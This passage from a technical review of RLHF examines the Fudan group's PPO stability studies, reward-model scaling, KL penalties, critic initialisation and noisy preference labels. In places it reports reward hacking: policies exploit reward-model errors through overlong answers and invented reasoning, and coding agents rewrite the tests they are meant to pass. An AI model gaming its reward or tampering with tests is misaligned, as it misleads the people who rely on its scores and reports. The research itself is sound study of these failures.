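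Test accuracy did not reveal these problems. The Chinese reward model was more accurate than the English one, but mainly because the two answers in a Chinese pair usually differed more in quality. After only 200 training steps, about a fifth of a pass through the data, both reward models were nearly as accurate as after a full pass. Yet the team got poor results when they started PPO from a 200-step reward model. Zheng and colleagues concluded that accuracy alone is not enough to judge a reward model, but they did not explain why.

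PPO can learn slowly even from a perfectly accurate reward model, partly because accuracy ignores the size of the gap between two scores. Suppose one reward model scores the preferred answer 0.2 higher than the other answer, and a second reward model scores it 2.0 higher. Both are correct, but the training loss is 0.60 for the first and 0.13 for the second. PPO learns from differences in score, so it learns slowly when the answers the policy usually writes all score about the same. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved a version of this using reward variance, the spread of scores across the answers that a policy is likely to give to one prompt. The minimum training time in the proof is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum ten times longer. Multiplying every score by ten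 doesn't help if the reward model separates excellent answers from terrible ones but barely distinguishes the middling ones that the policy produces.

The 200-step model had also seen only about a fifth of the comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that training a reward model four times on the same comparisons did not improve the policy's final quality, while using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. Either explanation, or both, could explain the Fudan result, and Zheng and colleagues published no measurements to distinguish them.

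### How a run collapses

Zheng and colleagues call their baseline vanilla PPO. They don't list everything it contained, but it apparently had no KL penalty, since they introduce that later as one of several possible additions. If so, the baseline was simpler than OpenAI's InstructGPT recipe, and its failure does not show that a faithful copy of that recipe would have failed in the same way.

The average reward rose and the training losses stabilized, but when human judges and GPT-4 compared the policy's answers with the SFT model's, they found that higher rewards did not mean better answers. Low losses were also weak evidence of improvement. The critic's loss, for example, measures how well the critic predicts the rewards, so it can be small even if the reward model is scoring the wrong things. When the judges' verdicts and the reward diverged, the answers became markedly longer, their perplexity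 dropped, and the policy's KL divergence from the reference model rose sharply.

The way PPO works suggests how this happens. A reward model might slightly overrate long answers with a certain kind of opening. If some of the policy's first answers fit that pattern, they score above the critic's prediction, and the update makes such answers more likely. The next batch contains more of them, including some that are even longer. After many rounds the policy writes little else, so it rarely samples an alternative that might have scored better. Zheng and colleagues found that by then the policy's answers lay outside the range of text on which the reward model had been reliable.

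The distribution of rewards also changed. The team scored answers to a fixed sample of prompts at several points in training. The distribution kept its shape while the run was stable, but after the collapse it had a long tail, meaning some answers scored far from the rest. An average can hide this kind of change. If 90 answers out of 100 stay at 1 and the other ten jump to 6, the average rises from 1 to 1.5, although nine users in ten get nothing better than before.

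Zheng and colleagues interpret the tail as a sign that prompts differ in how much reward they allow. A simple factual question has a best answer, and once the policy gives it, the policy can gain little more reward without exploiting the reward model. On their account, the best version of the policy should appear some time before the collapse, and training until the reward stops rising would go past it.

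### What to watch instead of the reward

The team found its warning signs by comparing good and bad runs. It settled on answer length, perplexity and KL divergence. Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about a text. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$ it is

$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right),$$

where $\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to token $y_t$ after the prompt and the earlier tokens. If every token in the answer had a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10, as though the model had picked among ten equally likely tokens each time. If every token had a probability of 0.8, it is 1.25.

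Here, the researchers compute perplexity on the policy's own answers, so a steep fall means the policy has become nearly certain of each next word, as one would expect from a model that has settled into stock phrases. Low perplexity is usually a good sign because researchers usually compute it on human-written text, where it means the model predicts human language well.

None of these measurements depends on the reward model, so a policy cannot improve them just by exploiting that model's mistakes. They also take little extra computation, since PPO already computes most of the probabilities they need, whereas a human evaluation takes days and money. They overlap, however, because part of a rise in KL divergence can come from longer answers. An answer's KL divergence is summed over its tokens, so at an average of 0.05 per token it is 5 for an answer of 100 tokens and 20 for one of 400.

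The measurements can reveal a serious failure but not which of two decent policies is better. Zheng and colleagues list the lack of a good performance indicator among their study's limitations. Longer text alone is not a sign of collapse, because length and perplexity moved in the same way early in all their runs, including those that stayed stable. The team thought this might reflect a bias in the reward model. They also chose the warning signs after seeing which runs had failed, mostly with one model size and one language, so only new runs could have shown how early the signs appear.

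Checks of this kind have since become routine. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general introduction, recommends tracking KL divergence and adjusting win rates for length, and warns against evaluating a policy only with the reward model that trained it. Newer methods look for individual bad answers. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model to discard information irrelevant to preferences. Answers that exploited the reward lay far from the SFT model's answers in the reward model's internal representation, while normal answers stayed close. They could therefore count the outliers during training and stop when there were too many. The method needs their reward model because the pattern did not appear in a standard one.

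Some failures may leave length and perplexity unchanged. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), another survey of the field by the Fudan group, treats wordiness as the most basic kind of exploitation. Its other examples include invented reasoning that leads to a correct final answer, and coding agents that rewrite the tests they are supposed to pass.

### What OpenAI had already found

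OpenAI had encountered the underlying problem before 2023, in its summarization project. It trained policies with KL penalties of different strengths and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with reference summaries. Mild optimization improved the summaries, but stronger optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

Gao and colleagues then measured the effect precisely. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and called its scores the gold reward. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller reward models. They trained policies with PPO against the smaller models and tracked both scores. The gold reward rose and then fell, following the formula

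$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}},$$

where KL is the divergence from the initial policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and its data. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, for example, the gold reward peaks at a divergence of about 20 and is back at its starting level by about 148. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they allowed more optimization before the decline set in.

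Gao and colleagues gave much the same explanation as the Fudan group later did: a rule such as "longer is better" works on the reward model's training data but fails on answers unlike that data. In a footnote, they mention that policies in other InstructGPT experiments had written very long answers when short ones would have been better.

Zheng and colleagues do not cite this paper or offer a formula, but they described the failure for people who have no gold reward to consult. Gao and colleagues could watch true quality decline because they had built the gold reward themselves. A team with real human preferences sees only a rising score and a steady loss, and Zheng and colleagues at Fudan showed what else to monitor. They also demonstrated the failure in a Chinese model with 7 billion parameters, using hired annotators, a setup close to what other Chinese laboratories were attempting.

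Such a team could not learn from either study how much divergence its data would support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The natural logarithm is 10.3 for Fudan's 30,000 Chinese training pairs and 12.0 for the 160,000 English ones, so five times the data would raise the ceiling on improvement by only about 8%, if the pairs were otherwise alike. These logarithms are not safe KL limits for a PPO run, though, because Aouad and colleagues tested other ways of optimizing, such as sampling many answers and keeping the best, and Gao and colleagues had found that PPO uses far more KL divergence than this for the same improvement.

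OpenAI and Fudan also reached different conclusions about the KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' runs, it had the same effect as early stopping and did not raise the gold reward at a given divergence, although they warned that this might depend on their settings. Zheng and colleagues considered limits on the policy's movement essential for long, stable training. The two findings are compatible because a team that can see the gold reward peak can stop there, while a team that can't has more use for a penalty that keeps the policy from drifting far past it.

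## Which changes kept PPO stable, and how good were the resulting models?

In the Fudan experiments, a KL penalty did the most to keep PPO stable over long runs. Normalizing and clipping the rewards helped for a limited time, and training the critic before the policy made the start of a run smoother. Zheng and colleagues combined these changes with a few others in a recipe they called PPO-max, and a 10,000-step run with it did not collapse. The resulting models still trailed ChatGPT, but annotators preferred them to the SFT models they started from, by a wide margin on harmful prompts and a modest one on ordinary requests.

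The team reported most of its comparisons as training curves rather than ratings of the answers. It looked for runs in which answer length, perplexity and KL divergence settled instead of drifting toward pattern collapse. This is a sensible way to find out what keeps PPO stable, but not which change produces the best answers.

### Limiting the rewards and advantages

PPO's updates grow with the size of the rewards, so a few extreme scores can dominate a batch. The mildest remedy, reward scaling, divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running sum of past rewards. This had helped in earlier research on PPO outside language, but in the Fudan runs the curves looked much the same with and without it. Dividing every reward by the same number leaves their order and relative spacing unchanged, so an answer that the reward model overrates still scores just as high relative to the others.

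Reward normalization and clipping goes further. It subtracts the average reward, divides by the standard deviation, and cuts off whatever exceeds a limit $\delta$:

$$\tilde{r}(x,y) = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \bar{r}}{\sigma(r)},\ -\delta,\ \delta\right).$$

Suppose the average reward is 1, the standard deviation is 2 and $\delta$ is 0.3. An answer that scores 1.6 and an answer that scores 7 both get a processed reward of 0.3. The policy therefore gets no extra reward for extreme scores, but it also gets no more reward for an excellent answer than for a good one.

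Reward clipping kept training stable for a while. Runs with different limits looked alike at first, but those with looser limits later changed the policy more and reached higher rewards. Zheng and colleagues did not take the higher rewards as a sign of better answers. Even with $\delta$ at 0.3, the curves kept climbing, and the team concluded that longer training would end in the same collapse. This may be partly because the limit moves with the average reward. If the average rises from 1 to 3, clipping starts at 3.6 instead of 1.6, so the policy can keep earning higher rewards. The team recommended combining a loose limit with some other constraint.

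A later experiment also suggests that rescaling rewards does little for quality. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced OpenAI's summarization project with open models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. It tested reward whitening, which divides the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation without changing their average. Models trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries, and GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred them less often. The difference in preference disappeared among summaries of similar length.

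The Fudan team also applied these operations to the advantages, normalizing them within each small batch of answers. Strictly limiting the advantages had about the same effect as limiting the rewards, but a good limit was harder to find, so the team preferred to adjust the rewards. It also advised against combining such changes, because limiting the advantages conflicted with limiting the critic's loss.

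In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) viewed advantage normalization more favorably. Their group, based mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, started from a PPO baseline and added three changes in turn. They tested the result on dialogue, with a 7-billion-parameter model and Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, and on programming problems, with a 34-billion-parameter model. A reward model not used in training scored the dialogue answers.

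| Training | Dialogue score | Introductory coding problems solved within five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.532 | 38.6% |
| Baseline PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% |

PPO itself produced nearly all the improvement on dialogue, and the three additions barely mattered. On code, baseline PPO made the model much worse, and advantage normalization reversed the damage. This difference probably comes from the rewards. A program earned 10 points if it passed every test and nothing otherwise, and such jumps produce very large advantages unless something shrinks them. A reward model trained on preferences gives smoother scores. The dialogue results are therefore the relevant ones for a group training a chatbot in 2023.

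Normalization can also make training less stable. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, a study led from Alibaba, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested popular changes one at a time on mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer and give a reward of 1 or 0. If 99% of the answers in a batch are correct, the standard deviation of the rewards is about 0.1, and dividing by it turns the advantage of a wrong answer from −0.99 into about −10. In their tests, leaving out the division steadied training on easy problems and made little difference on hard ones. The problem is less likely with a learned reward model, because it rarely gives almost every answer the same score.

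### Holding the policy near its starting point

Limits on rewards affect how hard the policy is pushed. The KL penalty instead charges the policy for how far it has moved. The Fudan team applied it token by token, as most implementations do. The reward model's score arrives only at the last token, but every token brings its own small deduction,

$$\eta\left(\log \pi^{\text{RL}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right).$$

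If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, a weight $\eta$ of 0.05 produces a penalty of about 0.035. If the policy gives the token a lower probability than the reference model does, the term becomes a small bonus. The critic therefore receives feedback about drift at every token of the answer.

Setting the weight of the KL penalty to 0.05 visibly steadied the later part of training, where other runs had drifted. Zheng and colleagues were struck that the answers improved considerably while the policy's KL divergence from the reference model stayed close to zero. When they varied the weight, lighter penalties consistently gave higher rewards and more drift. None of the weights removed the fluctuations at the start of training.

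The team also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying uncertain about the next token. The bonus counteracts the fall in perplexity that accompanies a collapse, and it needs no reference model. But a policy can maximize the bonus by making every token equally likely, which produces gibberish. For a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, that maximum entropy is about 10.3. The team had to cap the bonus at a threshold, and its runs failed when it moved the threshold by only 10%. Since a well-tuned bonus had no clear advantage over the KL penalty, the team recommended the penalty.

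The team also tested importance sampling, in which PPO's probability ratio corrects for answers from a slightly older policy. According to a tutorial the team consulted, a large store of old answers would make the advantage estimates wrong. The team tested the extreme case by fixing the old policy in that ratio to the reference model, as if the store had no limit. This did less damage than expected, with fluctuations only late in training. Adding the KL penalty gave the smoothest runs of all and removed even the early fluctuations, but the final policy was worse, since too much stability can mean that the policy hardly learns.

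The Fudan group's experiments supported the KL penalty much more than clipping. Changing PPO's clipping limit had little effect, and clipping, which restrains only single updates, did not provide the KL penalty's lasting stability. Later descriptions sometimes miss this difference. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), for example, credits the group with showing that PPO works because of constraints such as clipped updates or KL penalties.

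The clipping limit can matter in other settings. Liu and colleagues raised the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 while training models on mathematics. Models that had already been fine-tuned improved, but base models gained little or got worse. The lower limit had mostly clipped words such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which can open a new line of reasoning. Under that limit, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops rewarding the increase, so unusual continuations become common only slowly. Trying them is useful in mathematics because a program checks the result, but a flawed reward model will overrate some of them.

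### The disagreement with Anthropic

Anthropic used a KL penalty weight of 0.001 in its 2022 work and saw little effect. Fudan called the penalty critical, but its weight was 0.05, which is 50 times larger, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other.

The mathematics of the penalty makes the gap clearer. For a KL weight $\beta$, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward is, as Xu and colleagues set out in their background section,

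$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and differ in reward by 0.1, the ideal policy at a penalty weight of 0.05 prefers the better-scoring one by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7. At a weight of 0.001 the factor is $e^{100}$, so the ideal policy would practically never write the other answer. Anthropic's penalty therefore could not have kept its policies close to the starting point through a long enough run. They stayed fairly close because training ended before they had moved far.

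Model size is probably part of the reason Anthropic's runs remained useful with almost no penalty while Fudan's did not, since Anthropic's stability problems were also worse in its small models. Bai and colleagues also observed that the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. This is expected when a policy changes only slightly, because the gain in reward grows in proportion to the change while the divergence grows with its square. They inferred that most of their training stayed within this range of small changes. Zheng and colleagues found the relation weak in smaller models, so the Fudan policies may have left that range sooner.

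The effect of the penalty's weight also depends on the scale of the rewards. PPO-max normalizes the rewards before subtracting the penalty, so the weight applies to rewards with a standard deviation of about 1 before clipping. Multiplying all rewards by ten without changing the weight would make the penalty ten times weaker relative to the rewards. A group that copied a weight from another paper therefore also had to match that paper's reward scale to reproduce the setting.

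A KL penalty weight of 0.05 is not safe for every model either. Huang and colleagues used this weight throughout and trained each model size with four random seeds. Two of their 1-billion-parameter runs drifted to KL divergences of about 50 and 85, which is very high for summaries of at most 53 tokens. These runs scored higher than the others even after the penalty, yet GPT-3.5 picked their summaries over human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Some summaries consisted of whole sentences with the spaces removed. The best 6.9-billion-parameter policy, trained with the same penalty weight, won nearly 80% of such comparisons. The smallest reward model matched GPT-3.5's choices on only about 40% of the preference pairs, compared with 77% for the largest, so training with the smallest probably required a stronger penalty. Some of Huang's small runs failed while others with identical settings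 did not, which is a reason for caution about the Fudan curves, since Zheng and colleagues describe no repeats with different seeds.

By 2025, many groups that trained models to reason had dropped the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a widely copied method for reasoning, has no KL term in its objective, and *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to write very long solutions, follows *DAPO* in leaving it out. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) compared the options on a 7-billion-parameter model and got better average benchmark results without any KL constraint. These results don't necessarily contradict the Fudan group's, because these projects trained on problems with checkable answers. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) set their KL weight to zero because, they argue, a policy can't exploit a fixed rule the way it exploits a general reward model.

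Checkable answers don't remove the problem entirely. Liu and colleagues cut back the true-or-false questions in their training data because models often reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. But a rule that checks a number has far fewer exploitable errors than a model that estimates whether people will like an essay. Training with a learned reward model still usually includes the penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes it in August 2026 as a typical part of RLHF and gives the same reason for it as the Fudan group. The group's follow-up work reported stable training without the penalty after improving the reward model, which also suggests that how much restraint PPO needs depends on how reliable the reward is.

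### Where the critic and the policy start

In RLHF, the critic usually starts as a copy of the reward model, as at OpenAI. Zheng and colleagues pointed out that the reward model scores a finished answer, while the critic has to predict the outcome at every token. They compared this starting point with a critic copied from the SFT model and given a new, random output layer. They also trained the critic alone until its prediction error was close to zero before updating the policy.

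All of these runs reached similar results. They differed early in training, when an untrained critic made the updates fluctuate, apparently because the policy had no consistent direction to follow while the critic was still learning. Pre-training the critic reduced the fluctuation. The team recommended this instead of learning-rate warmup, the common practice of starting with very small updates and gradually enlarging them.

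Two years later, Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance found that the critic's starting point decided whether PPO worked at all when they trained a 32-billion-parameter model to solve competition mathematics problems with long chains of reasoning. With ordinary PPO, the solutions quickly became shorter and accuracy fell. They traced this to starting the critic from a reward model, which learns to give a meaningful score only at the end of an answer and tends to give low scores to the unfinished text before it. In an example from Huang and colleagues, their reward model's output rises from −4.87 at the first token of a summary to 0.65 at the last.

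A critic that starts as a copy of such a model predicts a low reward early in the answer and a higher one later, whatever the policy writes. PPO counts each rise as progress. Suppose the prediction rises by 0.01 per token and $\lambda$, the factor that weights later steps in the advantage estimate, is 0.95. A token with 100 tokens left after it then gets a false advantage of about 0.20, and one with five left gets about 0.05. Because earlier tokens get larger advantages than later ones, the policy learns to write shorter answers.

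To correct this, Yuan and colleagues froze the policy, had it generate answers, and trained the critic on the rewards those answers received. With solutions of up to about 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO solved 5.6% of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, on the first attempt. Pre-training the critic this way raised the score to 29.4%, and a further change to $\lambda$ raised it to 41.9%. In a comparison early in the main training, 100 steps of critic pre-training gave 30.1%, compared with 20.6% for 50 steps and 25.1% for 150.

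This supports the Fudan recommendation and shows why the effect looked modest in 2023. The Fudan models wrote chat answers, which give the critic's early errors fewer tokens to build up over. Their rewards also came from a learned model, while the ByteDance experiment used a rule that gave 1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one, so the size of its gain can't be applied to chatbots.

Answer length also affects the choice of $\lambda$. The Fudan team found that $\lambda = 0$ gave less noisy estimates than $\lambda = 1$ but was numerically less stable, and the team used 0.9 in its other experiments. At 0.9, the reward at the end of an answer has a weight of less than 0.01% in the estimate for a token 100 places earlier, so that estimate depends on the critic. Yuan and colleagues therefore trained the critic with $\lambda = 1$ and kept a lower value for the policy. *Open-Reasoner-Zero*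 reports steadier training with 1.0 than with 0.95, also on long solutions with checkable answers.

Others removed the critic. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, samples several answers to each prompt and compares them with one another. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)},$$

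and every token in the answer gets the same value. If two of eight answers are correct and the rewards are 1 and 0, each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. For the 7-billion-parameter models in the earlier memory estimate, doing without the critic would cut the requirement from about 252 gigabytes to 140. The price is more sampling and less detail, because GRPO cannot single out the step at which a solution went wrong. In the ByteDance tests, PPO with the corrected critic beat GRPO by 48.8% to 38.9% on the AIME when both could write up to about 16,000 tokens. A critic is therefore still worth having on some tasks, provided that it starts in good condition.

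Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the policy needs SFT first by running PPO directly on the pre-trained model. The model's language ability deteriorated badly, and its rewards stayed below those of the policy that had been through SFT. The team concluded that PPO needs a competent dialogue model to start from.

That conclusion holds for chat but not for reinforcement learning on language models in general. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) trained ten open base models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, without any SFT, using GRPO and a reward only for correct answers. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* also skipped SFT and rewarded only correct answers, but used PPO. *SimpleRL-Zoo* found that the difficulty of the problems had to match the model's ability. A base model that can already solve some of the problems gives the algorithm correct answers to reinforce, and the checking rule is just as reliable on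 clumsy text as on polished text. The Fudan reward model had learned from comparisons of chat answers, which differ from a base model's raw continuations, so its scores for those continuations may have been unreliable. The newer base models may also have been better starting points than a 2023 one.

### The PPO-max recipe

PPO-max puts the preferred option for each part of PPO together:

1. Start the policy and the reference model from the SFT model, and the critic from the reward model.
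2. Train the critic alone before the policy begins to change.
3. Generate answers in small batches and use them soon, so that the policy doesn't learn from outdated text.
4. Normalize and clip the rewards, using the mean and variance of past rewards.
5. Subtract a KL penalty at every token.
6. Limit the critic's loss and the overall size of each gradient update.
7. Add a pre-training loss, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, to preserve the model's general abilities.

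Little in this list was new. The KL penalty, the pre-training loss and the starting points for the four models came from OpenAI, and most of the rest came from older work on games and simulated robots. The Fudan group found out which of these borrowed parts mattered for a 7-billion-parameter chatbot and published the settings and code, the kind of information OpenAI and Anthropic had left out.

Training measurements stayed steady throughout the 10,000-step run. This shows that the combination of changes works, but not that every part is necessary. The team mostly tested each change by adding it to a simpler setup, except in the experiments on starting points, which changed one element of PPO-max at a time. Some parts had little measurable effect on their own. Different gradient limits, for example, produced curves that the team could hardly tell apart, and it left the limit on by default.

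Later work suggests that fewer changes may be enough. Liu and colleagues added two techniques to PPO's basic loss and used no critic. They subtracted the prompt's average reward from each reward and divided the result by the standard deviation of the whole batch, and they weighted every token equally regardless of the length of its answer. On six mathematics benchmarks, base models trained this way did better on average than those trained with GRPO or with DAPO, which uses more such techniques. Liu and colleagues also found that the effects of most of these techniques depend strongly on the model, the data and the kind of reward, so their results don't show that the same two would work for chatbots. Zheng and colleagues say they did not investigate the effect of model size, so it is also unclear whether PPO-max suits models of other sizes.

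*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field, still treats PPO as an important baseline in open-source training. It also notes that PPO takes a lot of compute, because it has to keep generating new answers and train a critic alongside the policy.

### Better than the SFT models, but than ordinary PPO?

For the final evaluation, the team applied PPO-max to an English and a Chinese SFT model. The resulting models answered each test prompt once, and none of the prompts had appeared in training. Annotators then compared each model's answers with those of the corresponding SFT model.

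The English PPO-max model beat the SFT model by a wider margin on harmful prompts than on prompts that tested helpfulness. On harmful prompts, annotators preferred the PPO-max model in 62% of comparisons and the SFT model in 5%. On helpfulness prompts, the figures were 44% and 30%. Excluding ties, the PPO-max model won 93% of comparisons on harmful prompts and 59% on helpfulness prompts. The Chinese model also improved on both kinds of prompt.

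In one example, a user asks for a scam that would work on old people. The SFT model describes a fake charity in numbered steps, while the PPO-max model refuses and explains why such schemes hurt people. Refusing is a fairly simple pattern for reinforcement learning to strengthen, and the SFT model started from a low level. Making answers more useful is harder, and annotators thought PPO-max had made them worse on nearly a third of the helpfulness prompts.

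When GPT-4 repeated the comparisons, its judgments broadly matched the annotators'. It rated more pairs as ties on harmful prompts, and its judgments showed a larger improvement in helpfulness. A preference for longer answers could explain the larger improvement. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favored PPO's summaries more as they got longer, but they could not tell whether the model was biased or the longer summaries were better.

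The evaluation compares PPO-max with SFT and ChatGPT but never with ordinary PPO, so it is evidence that this form of RLHF improved the models, not that PPO-max gives better answers than a simpler version would. The group reports that ordinary PPO reaches its best state some time before it collapses, and a policy saved at that point might have done as well with the annotators. The dialogue results of Xu and colleagues make this plausible, because later refinements added almost nothing to a basic PPO run, although their baseline already included a KL penalty. The clear advantage of PPO-max was that a run didn't have to be stopped at exactly the right moment. Zheng and colleagues say that they aimed at stability more than final performance, and that stability does not guarantee better performance.

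### Was it comparable to ChatGPT?

According to the paper's introduction, PPO-max achieved alignment performance comparable to ChatGPT's in tests on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The evidence is much narrower, because the team compared its models with gpt-3.5-turbo only on harmful prompts, with GPT-4 as the only judge. The English model lost on 45% of prompts before PPO and 24% after it, and the Chinese model's losses fell from 37% to 29%.

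The English improvement is large, but the Chinese one is less certain because Zheng and colleagues don't say how many prompts they used. With a hundred or so, a difference of 8 points could easily be chance. In both languages, fewer losses do not necessarily mean more wins. A model that learns to refuse will turn many losses into ties, since two polite refusals are about equally good. The paper's discussion of these results is more modest than its introduction and says that the models still lag behind ChatGPT.

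The evaluation does not compare the models with ChatGPT on helpfulness, which is most of what people use a chatbot for, and it gives no separate results for a 13-billion-parameter model. The results suggest that PPO-max brought small open models closer to ChatGPT in handling harmful requests. That was a real achievement for a university group in mid-2023, but it falls short of alignment comparable to ChatGPT's.

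The Chinese model also lost some of its knowledge during training. Its score fell after PPO on C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese from 52 subjects. Adding the pre-training loss recovered part of the drop. OpenAI had seen the same kind of decline, known as an alignment tax, with InstructGPT, and had partly reversed it the same way. The chart of these results labels the version without the loss "PPO-max", even though the written recipe includes it, so it is unclear which version the annotators had judged. Variants of this method are still in use. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), a paper on training safer models, combines a per-token KL penalty with a similar loss, but computes that loss on the SFT data, which is easier to obtain than the original pre-training text.

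## Can better preference data make PPO stable?

In the Fudan experiments, better preference data kept PPO stable without a KL penalty, at least for runs of 2,000 steps. Policies trained against an ordinary reward model suddenly drifted far from the reference model late in training, while those trained against a reward model with corrected labels drifted at an even pace. The corrections also made the chatbot much better at handling harmful requests, but hardly more helpful.

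These results come from *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, January 2024), the sequel to the group's study of PPO. The researchers, most of them at Fudan and others at Hikvision, a maker of surveillance cameras, looked for the cause of unstable training in the reward model instead of the algorithm. They started from reports by OpenAI and Anthropic that the people judging answers often disagreed. If people disagree on more than a quarter of comparisons, many labels are doubtful, and a reward model that learns from all of them equally will pick up errors that PPO can exploit.

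The team used the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 and Anthropic's HH-RLHF pairs, so this work was in English, unlike most of the runs in Part I. The data the group released contains 151,000 training pairs and 17,000 validation pairs, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for hh-rlhf-strength-cleaned*.

### Measuring how strong a preference is

A label records which answer the annotator chose, but not how much better it was. Wang and colleagues estimated this by training ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score and averaged the result over the ten models:

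$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\left[r_m(x,y_w) - r_m(x,y_l)\right].$$

Here $r_m$ is one of the ten reward models, $y_w$ is the answer the annotator chose and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The team calls this average the preference strength. It also computed the standard deviation of the ten gaps, which shows how much the reward models differ.

In an invented example with only three reward models, the chosen answer scores 0.5, 0.9 and 1.2, and the rejected answer scores 1.5, 1.3 and 1.9. The gaps are −1.0, −0.4 and −0.7, so the preference strength is −0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.24. All three models score the rejected answer higher, which suggests that the annotator may have picked the wrong one.

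In one pair from the dataset, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The annotator chose the reply "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice, and the pair has a strength of −5.86. In another pair, a user wants help with a running routine, and both replies ask what kind of running or program the user has in mind. That pair has a strength of 0.0027. In a third, a user asks for a singer's home address, and the refusal scores 9.16 higher than the reply that gives an address.

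About 25% of the training pairs had a negative strength, even though the reward models were trained to score the chosen answer higher on these same pairs. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, a November 2024 follow-up by members of the team, reported a share of about 15% in OpenAI's summarization data. One of its co-authors was at Baichuan.

To check the measure, the team had GPT-4 pick the better answer in each pair of the validation set, which was not used in training. The team sorted the pairs by strength and compared GPT-4's choices with the original labels in groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the labels on only 16.4% of pairs in the group with the lowest strength, 54.4% of pairs with strength near zero, and 95.6% of pairs in the group with the highest strength.

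This is good evidence that another judge would reverse labels with strongly negative scores. But 500 pairs are only about 3% of the validation set, and for pairs with scores near zero, GPT-4's agreement with the label is close to chance. The 25% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many labels are wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) used a different method, the label-error detection tool Cleanlab, and flagged 38.97% of HH-RLHF entries as possibly noisy.

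### Wrong labels or minority views?

Wang and colleagues also sorted the training pairs by strength, split them into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each. On the validation set, the reward models trained on the lowest two groups did worse than chance, those trained on the next two scored near 50%, and the rest did clearly better. The team therefore treated the lowest 20% of pairs as incorrect and the next 20% as ambiguous.

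When reward models do worse than chance on a set of labels, those labels conflict with the majority, but they may still be right. Bai and colleagues had found that reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons did far worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. HH-RLHF mixes the two kinds, so reward models that have mainly learned to favor refusals on similar prompts could give a negative score to a sound judgement about helpfulness.

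The ten reward models also learned from the same noisy labels. If most annotators overrate confident answers, all ten reward models will tend to overrate them too, and a more careful annotator's label will look like a mistake. Averaging removes random differences between the reward models, but not errors they share.

Some labels are probably mistakes. In a footnote, Bai and colleagues report that their crowdworkers occasionally found it confusing to pick the less harmful answer while trying to provoke harmful behavior, which often led to errors in early data collection.

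### Flipping, smoothing and the adaptive margin

The simplest correction is label flipping, which swaps the chosen and rejected answers in the pairs with the lowest strength. A reward model trained only on the bottom 20% of pairs, with their labels flipped, did about as well as one trained on normal pairs. When training on the whole dataset, the team flipped the bottom 10%.

Label smoothing keeps the original label but treats it as uncertain. If $p = \sigma(r_w - r_l)$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the annotator's choice, the loss becomes

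$$-(1-\alpha)\log p - \alpha \log(1-p).$$

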